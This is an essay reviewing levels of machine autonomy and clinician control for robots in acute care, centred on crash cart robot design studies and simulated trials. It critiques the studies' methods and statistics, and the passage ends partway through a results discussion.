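# How much autonomy robots should have in acute hospital care, and how clinicians keep control

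## Acute care teams and the scales used to describe machine autonomy

Acute care is the short-term hospital treatment of severe or sudden illness and injury. It takes place in emergency departments, in intensive care units and, when a patient collapses without warning, at that patient's bed. Machines have long been part of this care. Ventilators move air into lungs, monitors sound alarms, and pumps deliver drugs into veins at a rate a nurse has set. Newer machines sense more and do more without instruction. Hospitals and researchers have tried supply carts that point staff to the right drawer, robots that carry medicines along corridors, software that stops unsafe orders, devices that read heart rhythms or compress the chest, and pumps that adjust the dose themselves.

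Each of these machines has a level of autonomy, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task it does without a person's input. The choice of level matters more than usual in acute care because a wrong or late action can kill a patient within minutes. Requiring a person to approve every step can delay action, so it isn't automatically the safe choice.

### A resuscitation and its crash cart

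Suppose a patient's heart stops at night on a surgical ward. A nurse finds him, calls for help and starts chest compressions. Within a few minutes the resuscitation team arrives, perhaps six people, some of whom have never worked together. One person compresses the chest 100 to 120 times a minute, which is so tiring that a colleague takes over about every two minutes. Another stands at the head of the bed, keeps the airway open and gives oxygen. A third puts a line into a vein, and a fourth runs the defibrillator, which delivers electric shocks to the heart. A nurse hands out drugs and equipment, and if there are enough people, someone records events and times. The leader, usually a senior doctor, tries to stay out of the hands-on work, gives the orders and eventually decides whether to continue.

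The supplies come from the crash cart, the wheeled cabinet of drugs and equipment used in resuscitation. Staff group its drawers by purpose (drugs in one, breathing tubes in another, needles and fluids in a third) and often keep the defibrillator on top. A breakable seal shows whether anyone has opened the cart since the last check. An ordinary cart saves staff from walking to fetch supplies, but a nurse who opens one twice a year will still have to search it, since layouts differ between hospitals and sometimes between wards.

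Errors in this setting have ordinary causes. Alarms sound and several people talk at once, so when someone calls out an order to the room, nobody may carry it out, or two people may. Teams train to prevent this by addressing each order to a named person, who repeats it aloud. People in a hurry also confuse similar-looking packages more easily. Adrenaline, the main drug for a stopped heart, comes in two common strengths, one ten times as concentrated as the other. The team often doesn't know the man's allergies, his wishes about resuscitation, or what drugs he had an hour ago. It can also lose track of its own work. Guidelines for adults call for 1 milligram of adrenaline into a vein every three to five minutes while the heart remains stopped, and a team that has lost count may skip or double a dose.

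A machine could help with some of this. A light on the right drawer would shorten the search and a reliable clock would keep count of doses, though neither would correct a leader's wrong diagnosis. Each would also add a signal to a room that already has too many.

### Ten levels, and then four functions

The best-known scale of machine autonomy comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. A person's direct remote control of a robot is called teleoperation. The practical problem was how much of the operator's work a computer could take over, and the report ranked the possibilities from 1 to 10. The table paraphrases the later version that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens,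 2000) made standard.

| Level | Division of work between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
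| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program selects this |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The scale measures who controls an action. Up to level 4, the person acts. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking first, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what people find out afterwards. This difference matters at the bedside because if a machine gives a dose and nobody hears of it, somebody may well give another.

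Level numbers vary between versions of the scale, so a "level 4" cited without its version can be off by one. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, paraphrase the 1978 list, in which the computer suggests a single option at level 3. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots that follows the 2000 version, puts the single suggestion at level 4. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

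The scale is also hard to apply to a resuscitation because its levels describe one person and one computer, whereas the team around the bed has six members. At level 6, a cart allows time for a veto, but the level doesn't specify whether that veto belongs to the leader, who is watching the heart monitor, or to the nurse beside the drawers. If the team hasn't decided this in advance, everyone may leave the objection to someone else.

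Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten-level scale but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A single system can automate each function to a different degree. A heart monitor, for example, gathers the electrical signal entirely by itself and does part of the analysis by labelling rhythms and sounding alarms, but it neither chooses treatment nor gives it. Rating each function separately describes the monitor more accurately than a single number would.

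The paper offered this model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It reasoned that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing some of it, and can create new coordination work. Designers should therefore first consider how automation affects the operator, such as through workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. For example, a faster drawer on a crash cart doesn't help if the nurse now has to watch the cart as well as the patient.

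### Scales for robots and medical devices

Robots raise a further difficulty because they move in the same space as the people they work with. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out a scale for robots from teleoperation to full autonomy. It divides a task into sensing, planning and acting, and assigns each part to the person, the robot or both. The middle of the scale separates robots that work until a person steps in from robots that call for a person when they get stuck. This difference matters a good deal in a resuscitation, because the team needs someone watching the first kind of robot, or someone free to respond when the second kind calls.

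Although the framework has several parts, it still ends in a single scale. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* objects that researchers on human-robot interaction, including Beer, Fisk and Rogers, have mostly treated autonomy as a single scale of human involvement. How researchers define autonomy affects how they interpret experiments. Suppose people hesitate to approach a robot, and two researchers both report this as an effect of "autonomy". A researcher who takes autonomy to mean the user's loss of control will attribute the hesitation to that loss, while one who takes it to mean a sophisticated mind will say that the robot's intelligence felt threatening.

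Surgeons and the engineers who work with them use a shorter scale. Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots in 2017, and Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, use a modified version whose ancestry they trace to self-driving vehicles:

- Level 0: no autonomy
- Level 1: robot assistance
- Level 2: task-level autonomy
- Level 3: supervised autonomy
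- Level 4: high-level autonomy
- Level 5: full autonomy

The level names are vague, but the step from 2 to 3 has a clear practical meaning. At level 2, the robot performs a limited task, such as a row of stitches, and the surgeon has to notice and correct anything that goes wrong. From level 3, the robot itself must recognise unexpected events and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over. Nagy and Haidegger placed the research of 2022 at level 2. The scale thus measures how much of an operation the robot can manage and who has to notice problems, rather than the right of approval that Sheridan and Verplank ranked.

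Nagy and Haidegger also considered the level of autonomy insufficient by itself, so they added two five-point scales, one for the complexity of the surroundings and one for the complexity of the task. Moving rings between pegs on a rigid training board is at the bottom of the task scale, and stopping acute bleeding is at the top. A robot may reach level 2 autonomy when moving rings and still be useless for stopping a patient's bleeding. The same caution applies to any acute care machine that has worked only in a quiet simulation room.

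IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives makers of medical equipment guidance on devices with some degree of autonomy. According to Nagy and Haidegger, the 2017 edition recommends rating a device on four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The list resembles that of Parasuraman and colleagues, but usefully ends with monitoring as a task that must be assigned to a person or a machine.

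The four functions are easiest to see in closed-loop control, in which a machine measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment to hold a target. For example, a pump can keep blood pressure near a value chosen by a doctor. Many times an hour, its program works out possible dose changes, picks one, alters the flow and measures the pressure again. The machine performs all four functions. The doctor still controls the target and limits and can stop the pump, and somebody still has to notice if the pressure sensor has slipped.

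### One order for adrenaline

In the bedside example, the team needs adrenaline. The table describes five carts, from an ordinary cart to one that does most of the nurse's preparation.

| What the cart does | Who decides | Who acts | Ten-level scale | If the cart is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays passive | Team | Nurse finds the drug, prepares it and gives it | 1 | Does not arise |
| Lights the drug drawer when a dose falls due | Team, after a suggestion | Nurse | 4 | Nurse ignores the light |
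| Opens the drawer on request | Team | Cart opens the drawer, nurse does the rest | No clear place | Nurse shuts the drawer |
| Opens the drawer unless someone objects within a few seconds | Cart, subject to veto | Cart opens the drawer, nurse does the rest | 6 | Nurse shuts the drawer |
| Prepares the dose in a syringe | Team or cart, depending on the design | Cart prepares, nurse injects | From 5 upwards if the cart starts the process, no clear place if the team does | Nurse must spot a wrong drug or strength, then discard it |

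Even a light on a cart's drawer is ambiguous, because it looks the same to an onlooker whatever triggered it. If the cart lights the drawer because its timer has run out, the light is a suggestion about treatment. When the cart lights it because the nurse has asked where the adrenaline is, the light only shows where the drug is stored, and the doctor alone chose to give it.

The cart that opens on request fits the ten levels badly, because level 5 describes a machine that carries out its own suggestion, and this cart makes none. Rating the functions separately solves the problem, since the decision can stay at level 1 while the action is rated as automatic.

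The levels rank a machine's freedom to act and leave out the harm a wrong act would do. Opening the drawer without a request ranks at level 6, but if the machine does this by mistake, someone can push the drawer shut in a second or two. Preparing a syringe on the leader's explicit order is more dangerous, even though a person makes the whole treatment decision. The nurse can't tell what a clear liquid is or how strong it is by looking at it, so she or he has to rely on the label. The right dose also depends on the diagnosis. An adult with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, usually gets about half a milligram of adrenaline into the thigh muscle. Injecting the full milligram used for cardiac arrest into a vein could cause a lethal heart rhythm in a patient whose heart is still beating.

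Override, a clinician's power to stop, reverse or ignore what the machine does or advises, changes along the same path. The nurse can ignore a light, shut a drawer or throw away a syringe, but nobody can remove adrenaline once it has been injected into a vein. The injection is therefore the step that most needs human control, and all five carts leave it to the nurse.

A cart might also keep a drawer locked because its log shows that the drug was given one minute ago. This would be a hard stop, an alert that blocks an action instead of only warning about it. It could prevent a double dose, but it could also keep the drug from a patient whose earlier dose leaked out of a displaced line. The ten levels rank how freely a machine acts, and they have no obvious place for a machine that prevents people from acting.

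### Four entries in place of one number

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that work with clinicians, proposes that every report on a clinical robot should describe four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and answers for the result.

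Two of the carts show why this is useful. The cart that opens on a spoken request can recognise a drug's name and move a drawer. It gives no advice, stops after each command, and leaves all the authority with the team. The timer cart has almost no physical capability beyond a lamp, but it gives advice about treatment, and its clock runs through the whole resuscitation without anyone touching it. The leader still decides on each dose. The timer cart is the more autonomous of the two when ranked by influence on decisions, but the less autonomous when ranked by physical action. A hospital choosing between them would learn more from the eight short entries than from either ranking.

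Wu and colleagues depart somewhat from their own advice by sorting systems into four overall levels: low, assistant, task-based and high. They rate robots for structured patient intake and for long-term companionship as "high", but a robot that carried out automatic repairs of the aorta through the blood vessels, in a first study of four patients, as only "task-based". This makes sense if the level records how seldom a person has to intervene. It would be a poor guide to danger, though a reader who saw only the labels could easily take it for one.

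The review's further requests are more useful. Reports should state the boundary of the task, the event that makes the machine stop or call for help, and how often people intervened. They should count routine confirmations separately from urgent rescues, since approving a drawer and pressing the stop button are both "interventions". The review sets no universal thresholds, on the grounds that tolerable delay or error differs from task to task. The proposal is based on a reading of the literature, and whether such reporting makes care safer remains to be tested.

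### Sharing control and losing it

Most of the carts above use shared control, in which clinicians make the decisions and the machine assists, monitors or carries out bounded steps. Clinicians asked about crash cart robots tend to prefer this arrangement. Engineers often use the term more narrowly, to mean that a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time. When one hands the whole task to the other, engineers call it trading control. *Dyadic Partnership(DP)* (Navab and Jiang, 2026) gives an example of shared control in the narrower sense. During an ultrasound scan, the robot keeps the probe pressed against the skin while the clinician steers it.

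Navab and Jiang complain that the concept is loosely defined, and that no accepted framework exists for how a machine's share should change as the task gets harder or the machine's confidence falls. They also regard sharing control as a stage on the way to full autonomy. They argue that remote-controlled systems are limited by their operators' skill, attention and availability, and that autonomous robots could bring expert treatment to places without experts. Wu and colleagues instead want clinical autonomy to stay bounded and under human authority. Experts are scarce on a ward at three in the morning, which favours Navab and Jiang's argument. But an expert is also the person who would notice the machine's mistakes, and their paper sets out a concept and reports no trial in patients showing that the machine could do without one.

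Researchers can study how staff respond to an autonomous robot before anyone has built one. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person secretly operates a robot that appears to act by itself. For example, a cart may appear to work at level 6 while someone with a remote control makes its decisions. Participants' reactions can be informative, but they are not evidence that a machine could make those decisions. Such experiments often include the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task, covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Because these ratings measure how hard the work felt, they can't show whether the patient got the right drug.

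Human control can fail even when a clinician formally has it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. In the first case, the cart lights the wrong drawer and the nurse takes an ampoule from it without reading the label. In the second, the timer fails, no light comes on, and nobody thinks of the next dose.

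The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person who only supervises an automated system loses the awareness or skill needed to take over. Concern about it predates clinical robots. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, because the usual design left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hard ones to handle. In intensive care, for example, a pump might hold a patient's blood pressure steady for six hours while the patient is bleeding. When the pump reaches its dose limit, it sounds an alarm and hands over control to the nurse. She has full authority over the dose,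 but only about a minute to work out that the patient is bleeding.

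## What clinicians asked of a crash cart robot

In interviews and workshops, some of the health workers who would have to work beside an autonomous crash cart told researchers what goes wrong at the bedside and what they want from a robot, then helped to design one that might fix those problems. This method, called co-design, relies on health workers' expertise in their own work. That expertise doesn't extend to machines that nobody has built, and many of the robots in these studies existed only as descriptions, drawings or cardboard models.

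### A cart that drives itself and leads the team

*Coordinating Clinical Teams* (Taylor, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports on three months of design work with nurses from five US hospitals and six clinical disciplines, including critical care, paediatrics and anaesthesia. The researchers were planning software that would let a mobile robot detect a group of people, track them, predict where they will move next and interact with them. They had already built the detection part, which beat the best earlier method by 10% in accuracy. They had not yet settled how the robot should behave towards a clinical team, and asked the nurses.

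The nurses imagined a crash cart that drives itself to the patient, opens its own drawers and guides the team through the resuscitation step by step. Nobody would have to push the cart, so staff who heard the call could go straight to the bed and start work. This design gives the cart a good deal of autonomy. Because a cart that guides the team also has a record of which drawer comes next, its designers will be tempted to let it open that drawer before anyone asks.

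The nurses also wanted help deciding where to stand. Resuscitation teams form on the spot, and their members get in each other's way. A robot that tracks people could work out where each person should stand and direct them there, which Taylor and colleagues call choreography. A bad instruction would usually waste only a few seconds, since anyone can see when the suggested place is already taken.

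### Stopping the line

In some factories, any worker who sees a fault may halt the production line. In a hospital, to "stop the line" means to speak up and halt an unsafe act, whoever is committing it. Nurses are well placed to do this because they spend the most time with the patient. But they rank below doctors, and a nurse who challenges a doctor may face consequences and keep quiet the next time. Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate of over 400,000 preventable deaths a year in US hospitals, 70% of them due to breakdowns in team communication. The estimate of total deaths is at the high end of a disputed range, but the problem is real even at much lower numbers.

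Hospitals already have checklists and team training for this purpose. Both have improved safety, according to the paper, but adoption is poor and their sharpest critics are at the top of the hierarchy. The nurses suggested that a robot could act as a neutral third party. If a doctor skipped a checklist or touched something unsterile during a sterile procedure, the robot would notice and tell the doctor, so the nurse wouldn't have to.

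This wish requires more autonomy than it may seem to. If a nurse has to press a button to make the robot object, and the doctor can see her press it, the doctor will know the objection is hers. To shield her, the robot must watch the procedure, recognise the error and speak up without prompting. The robot then has to judge a clinician's conduct by itself, which is harder than opening a drawer, but it cannot block anything and the doctor can still carry on.

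The design could also weaken the safeguard it is meant to support. A nurse who relies on the robot to object may take its silence as approval and say nothing about an error it missed, which would be a form of automation bias. It is also doubtful that the robot would be "neutral", because somebody has to write the rules it enforces, and its cameras would record nurses as well as doctors. In *Hospitals of the Future*, a later study of emergency departments, Taylor, Murakami and colleagues (2022) compare such monitoring to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. They warn that robots could deepen the imbalances of power in a hospital. Above all, the 2019 study was of nurses, so it can't show whether doctors who ignore a checklist would listen to a robot.

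### Help with decisions, errors and supplies

Taylor and Lee studied the crash cart again in 2024, with other colleagues and ten health workers. The participants first described the difficulties they face during bedside care and then imagined robots that could reduce them. Three roles emerged: supporting medical decisions, detecting errors and delivering supplies. The participants preferred shared control because they wanted people to stay in charge where a mistake can kill. In practice, shared control differs a good deal from role to role.

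The health workers thought a robot could help with decisions by giving the team a shared mental model, a common understanding of what has happened and what should happen next. A screen on the cart could show the time of the last adrenaline dose and count down to the next heart rhythm check, while the leader still chooses the treatment. But if nobody logs a dose, the screen would mislead the whole team, whereas without it someone might have remembered the injection and objected.

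They also wanted the robot to give procedural steps to staff with little hospital experience. Guidance would probably help these staff most, but shared control is also weakest with them, because it depends on a clinician who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. An experienced nurse will notice when the cart recommends a step that makes no sense for the patient, whereas a new colleague may approve the step without really checking it.

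Error detection has to run continuously, without waiting for a request, or it will miss errors that nobody suspects. Clinicians can't approve every check, but they can decide whether to accept a warning. Their control also depends on who set the rules for warnings beforehand.

Supply delivery involves the most movement and the least clinical judgement, but it still affects safety. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) describe retrieving supplies from crash carts as a prominent source of medical errors, so a machine that fetches the right item quickly could reduce errors as well as save steps.

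A project at Cornell Tech in New York took the delivery idea as far as a full-size model. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, describes workshops held for three hours a week over 14 weeks. In them, 22 volunteers designed robots for an emergency department, a sleep clinic and a long-term rehabilitation facility. The emergency team first drew six roles, from registering patients to helping with their discharge, then built three cardboard prototypes and finally one machine that dispenses medical kits from a body like a vending machine. In one of the team's scenarios, a doctor chooses a kit, and the robot works out its own route and has the kit in the room by the time the doctor arrives.

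Participants asked for fewer functions as the designs became more concrete. The emergency team set aside a check-in assistant and kept the one function that a doctor had called most useful. Participants also began to consider blocked corridors, and one suggested that the robot look for another route. By the end, they were describing robots that do routine logistics while people provide oversight and flexibility.

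This adds only weak support for shared control. The organisers had decided in advance that participants would design for tasks that take staff away from patients, such as paperwork and avoidable walking. People designing for those tasks have no reason to ask for a machine that chooses a dose. The organisers also encouraged participants to see robots as collaborators instead of replacements, so the participants were partly repeating what they had heard. Eight of the 22 participants were health workers, and two of those were emergency department doctors. The paper's list identifies none of the eight as a nurse, though one gave no specialty and the American Technion Society's *Co-Designing Care* mentions nurses in its account of the project. If no nurses took part, that is a serious gap in the design of a robot that fetches supplies.

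### What intensive care staff would hand over

The most detailed account of the limits clinicians would set on robots comes from intensive care. In *Clinicians’ Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation*, Song (2025) interviewed seven nurses, six doctors and two advanced practice providers (clinicians with extended training, such as nurse practitioners) from hospitals in the southeastern United States. Each interview lasted up to an hour. Three researchers then sorted the statements by theme.

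The participants named 78 tasks that a robot might help with. Of these, 50 involved direct patient care, and in 30 of those the robot would carry out a procedure. Only 19 were indirect tasks, such as cleaning and delivering supplies.

Clinicians were more selective when they had to set priorities. Song gave them 19 tasks from the literature, let them add their own, and asked them to pick the seven best suited to a robot. Answering the call button, acting as a patient's personal assistant, checking blood glucose and repositioning a patient in bed ranked near the top. Pressing buttons on an infusion pump, adjusting a ventilator and changing the oxygen flow ranked lower.

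An engineer would rank these tasks very differently, because pressing a button is among the easiest things a robot can do and turning a heavy, unconscious person is among the hardest. The clinicians ranked the tasks by how much judgement each seems to need, which is a sensible criterion but not a very good measure of danger. Song points out that repositioning needs close attention when a patient has chest tubes, drains, pressure wounds or a ventilator. A robot that pulled out a breathing tube while turning a patient could kill them, just as a wrong ventilator setting could. A wrong glucose reading could also cause harm, because staff may base an insulin dose on it.

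Participants were choosing their favourite tasks, so a task could miss the top seven without anyone objecting to it. In the interviews, however, some ruled out ventilators altogether, and some ruled out physiotherapy, which others wanted a robot to assist with.

A nurse gave the best reason for keeping control. She said of her training that "you're not treating the monitor. You're treating a patient", and explained that monitors are often wrong and nurses have to use their judgement. Three participants described this kind of judgement and doubted that a robot could exercise it. This is a real way for an autonomous machine to fail. A pump that acts on a blood pressure reading has only that reading, while a nurse can see that the patient is awake and pink and that the sensor has come loose. An engineer could respond with a second sensor or a test for implausible values, and the disagreement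 would then be about something measurable.

Three other participants pointed out that hospitals already injure patients. They were right to raise this, because the alternative to a robot is a tired human team, not a perfect one. No one interviewed could say whether a robot or a human team makes fewer mistakes.

Six clinicians feared that intensive care patients, who are often already isolated, would lose human contact. Ten insisted that robots must comply with medical privacy law, and five thought that cameras and microphones would make breaches more likely. One worried about recordings "being used against staff", while three others said that people who follow protocol have nothing to fear. Clinicians also mentioned cost and job insecurity.

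Some participants' preference for control was provisional. Three said they would trust a robot with direct care more once they had watched one work in their own unit without complications. One proposed starting with low-risk functions and less fragile patients, then expanding. These responses are much more like requests for evidence than principles about what robots should be allowed to do.

Song reports no significant difference between the professions in how they perceived the tasks (P = 0.22). The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares how often nurses, doctors and advanced practice providers made statements under each theme. Two groups could talk about ventilators equally often and hold opposite views. The data were also sparse. The reported degrees of freedom imply 52 themes, so about 470 statements across those themes and three professions average roughly three per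 cell. With so few, the test could easily have missed real disagreements between nurses and doctors.

### What people accept and what is safe

Clinicians know bedside care and want shared control, but their preference shows that shared control is safer only if they can predict how well they and a machine would perform together. These studies provide no evidence that they can.

The samples are small, with ten health workers in the 2024 crash cart study and 15 in intensive care, but their size matters less than their purpose. Song stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes. That is a reasonable way to learn what views clinicians in those hospitals express, but it doesn't show how many clinicians hold each view or whether the views are correct. Song also acknowledges that people interested in robots may be overrepresented, because participants had answered a flyer.

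Only one of Song's seven nurses had ever encountered a non-surgical robot in health care, so the others had to imagine one. Taylor and colleagues (2022) distinguish work as imagined, which is what designers and managers believe happens in a hospital, from work as done, which is what staff actually do there. How staff imagine using a robot can likewise differ from how they would use it. In their study, emergency workers responded to a picture of a future department with moving walls and robots on the ceiling. Their answers can give designers ideas, but a clinician won't learn from a picture whether she would stop reading labels after the cart has been right 50 times in a row. To find that out, researchers have to put a cart in the room, and they have since done so with robots that only seemed autonomous, as *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes.

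The preference may also come from a general attitude to robots. *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) summarises earlier findings that people experience autonomous robots as more threatening than non-autonomous ones, and that at work they prefer to see robots as equipment. If clinicians share this attitude, they would favour shared control even where the autonomous machine made fewer errors. Fear for one's job also gives a person a motive to keep decisions in human hands that has nothing to do with the patient. Such motives don't make anyone wrong, and whether the nurse is right about monitors doesn't depend on how secure her job is, but they do make a count of preferences poor evidence about safety.

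Clinicians could also be too willing to give tasks to robots. The intensive care staff ranked repositioning patients near the top of their list despite the tubes, and the nurses in 2019 wanted a robot to do the speaking up. Their preferences are therefore not a cautious lower limit on autonomy.

But a tool protects no one if staff reject it. *Toward human-centered shared autonomy AI paradigms for human-robot teaming in healthcare* (2024) warns that a system may become unusable or even harmful if its designers ignore users' authority, needs and experience. It gives the example of robotic arms that people control with brain signals, where fatigue and mental load have been among the barriers to practical use. Hospital checklists improve safety, but they protect fewer patients than they could because many teams don't use them properly.

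I think this reply is right, but only up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous cart would prevent half of all dosing errors, but staff use it in only one resuscitation out of five. It would then prevent a tenth of the errors. A simpler cart that staff always use, and that prevents a fifth of the errors, would do twice as well. Preference data should therefore inform the choice of design. But if a cart causes more errors than it prevents, it will hurt more patients if staff are more willing to use it.

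The nurses in 2019 wanted a robot that would challenge doctors, but resistance from doctors could prevent its adoption, just as it has held back the checklist. If a hospital builds only what everyone at the bedside will accept, doctors can veto a machine meant to catch their errors.

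## Crash cart robots in simulated emergencies

After the design studies, Angelique Taylor and her colleagues at Cornell University built crash cart robots and tested them with emergency staff. The patients were mannequins, and a person secretly or discreetly operated the cart in every trial. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* explains that the researchers considered full automation an unacceptable risk at that stage because a mistake in an emergency room can kill. They wanted to find out what a cart should do before anyone wrote software to do it.

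### From a tool cart to motorised drawers

The first prototype was a discarded red tool cart on the motorised base of a hoverboard, a self-balancing scooter. The researchers held it together with a metal frame, cardboard and tape, and drove it by remote control. It could only move. They showed videos of it to two emergency medicine educators, who thought a moving cart would be useful but wanted it to look like a crash cart, because staff in a hurry may not recognise anything else, and to help staff choose supplies.

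The researchers therefore bought a six-drawer cart for $580, put it on a hoverboard base and attached two small electric pistons to each drawer. An operator could drive the cart towards a nurse and push open the drawer she needed. The drawers had to open quickly without startling anyone or throwing instruments onto the floor, and the researchers chose pistons with a top speed of 5 centimetres a second. To the people around the bed, the cart would have seemed to pick a drawer and open it without asking, which is at least level 7 on the ten-level scale.

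### Lower workload from a cart that people disliked

The researchers took the cart with motorised drawers to a two-day training event for staff who treat children. Teams of six to eight spent 30 minutes treating a patient simulator, a mannequin that can breathe and bleed. Four teams worked with the robot and nine with an ordinary cart. Afterwards, participants completed the NASA-TLX, and those who had worked with the robot also rated it on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

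Average workload was lower with the robot (56.8) than with the ordinary cart (64.0; p = 0.04). But the robot scored only 39.4 for usability, compared with about 68 for a typical product. Participants found it needlessly complex and cumbersome, had little confidence in using it, and thought they would need a technician's help.

There are good reasons to doubt that the robot made people's work easier. People found it very awkward, and most participants overlooked the opening drawers, so the drawers are unlikely to have saved them much searching. The robot teams also effectively had an extra person, because a researcher moved their cart for them. And the training sessions ranged from trauma to difficult airways, so an uneven mix of scenarios could by itself have produced a difference in workload.

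The p-value also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treats each participant's rating as independent, although teammates share a patient, a leader and a scenario. If six people in each team answered, and teammates' ratings had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of each condition's average would be 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5 times what the test assumes. The reported t-value of 2.08 would fall to about 1.7, and the p-value would rise to roughly 0.1. With only four robot teams, one unusually calm leader could account for much of the difference.

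### How the cart got in the way

The video recordings were more informative than the questionnaires. The researchers sorted the problems they saw into suggestive, obstructive and distractive failures.

Suggestive failures occurred when people didn't understand what the cart was recommending. It seemed obvious to the designers that an opening drawer meant "take something from here", but participants who were busy with a patient commonly ignored it and opened several drawers in a row until they found what they wanted.

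The hoverboard base caused obstructive failures because a hardware limitation prevented people from pushing the cart by hand. Participants tried to move it, met resistance and sometimes had to squeeze around it to reach equipment. Anyone can push an ordinary cart aside, and the robot lacked this effective override.

In distractive failures, the cart drew attention away from the patient. It moved suddenly, stopped without warning or bumped into things, and people looked up from urgent work. One participant yelled at the cart because it moved while they were trying to take something out.

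A person was making the robot's decisions, so none of these failures came from bad decision-making software. Remote control explains part of the trouble, and a good navigation program might drive more smoothly than the operator did, but it wouldn't make an opening drawer easier to understand. The researchers also concluded that motorised drawers are useful only if they close by themselves as well. Such a drawer has to detect the hand of anyone still reaching into it.

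### What counts as a prompt

The researchers' third prototype focused on information rather than movement. They fitted a cart with a speaker, a small computer and a strip of lights along the drawers. An operator used a screen to trigger the lights, spoken messages and alert sounds. The researchers demonstrated the cart to four health workers but did not test it with a team before publishing the design.

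Two of the four liked the idea of a metronome sound to pace chest compressions. One wanted lights inside the drawers as well, because a nurse still has to search the compartments of a lit drawer. Others suggested that the cart give the full name of each drug and guide staff through a sequence, such as adrenaline from one drawer and then needles from another.

The researchers also drew up rules for future carts. A cart should help only when prompted, and clinicians must be able to override it, for example by stopping it. It should be passive inside the patient's room and more active outside, where it could detect that supplies are low, drive to the storeroom and ask staff to restock it when they have time.

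How much the rule about prompting restricts a cart depends on what counts as a prompt. The researchers describe the cart in the patient's room as responding to people's requests or to its sensors. A motion sensor might register that a nurse has opened the wrong drawer, and the speaker would warn her. Nobody asks for that warning, or for a reminder that the next dose is due. Counting sensor readings as prompts would allow a cart to monitor everything and interrupt whenever it is programmed to. But if only a person's request counts, the cart can't do the continuous error checking that health workers wanted.

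It would be better to have separate rules for movement and information. In the trial, the cart caused the obstruction and much of the distraction by moving on its own, which fairly directly supports a ban on unrequested movement near the bed. The cart had no voice, so the trial doesn't provide similar support for banning short spoken warnings.

### Speech, lights or an ordinary cart

In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) tested speech and lights separately at a two-day training event. They randomly assigned 115 participants to a cart with speech, a cart with blinking drawer lights or an ordinary cart, and ran four sessions of nine or ten people with each type of cart.

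The simulated patient was a 12-month-old boy with a blocked or failing shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. During the 15-minute session, his condition worsened and his heart stopped. Actors playing his family cried, shouted and interrupted with questions, and the team had to discuss a do-not-resuscitate decision without the paperwork at hand. These conditions made the session much more like a real emergency than a test in a quiet laboratory would be.

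Two physician assistants took turns operating the robot from a tablet hidden behind it. In the speech condition, the operator pressed a button to ask, through the speaker, which item the person was looking for. When the person answered "epinephrine", the American name for adrenaline, the operator looked it up in a catalogue and pressed another button to announce which drawer it was in. In the lights condition, the operator made the lights on the correct drawer blink.

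Only 45 of the 115 participants returned a workload questionnaire, partly because they had just ten minutes between sessions. Responses came from 19 of 39 people in the speech condition, 11 of 38 in the lights condition and 15 of 38 with the ordinary cart. If the people who struggled most with the lights were more or less likely than others to respond, the workload comparison would be biased.

Tanjim and colleagues first tested the six workload ratings together and found no significant difference between the three conditions (p = .086). In their methods section, they name Pillai's trace, a version of this test that copes better with violated assumptions, but they report the result from another version, Wilks' lambda. They then tested each rating separately. The conditions differed significantly in effort (p = .006), and the difference in mental demand fell just short of significance (p =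 .054). Physical demand, time pressure, performance and frustration did not differ significantly.

According to the paper's abstract, speech significantly reduced both mental demand and effort compared with both the lights and the ordinary cart. The pairwise tests support only three of these four comparisons.

| Claim in the abstract | Result of the pairwise test |
|---|---|
| Less effort with speech than with lights | Significant (p = .021) |
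| Less effort with speech than with the ordinary cart | Significant (p = .019) |
| Less mental demand with speech than with lights | Significant (p = .042), after an overall test that was not |
| Less mental demand with speech than with the ordinary cart | No significant difference reported |

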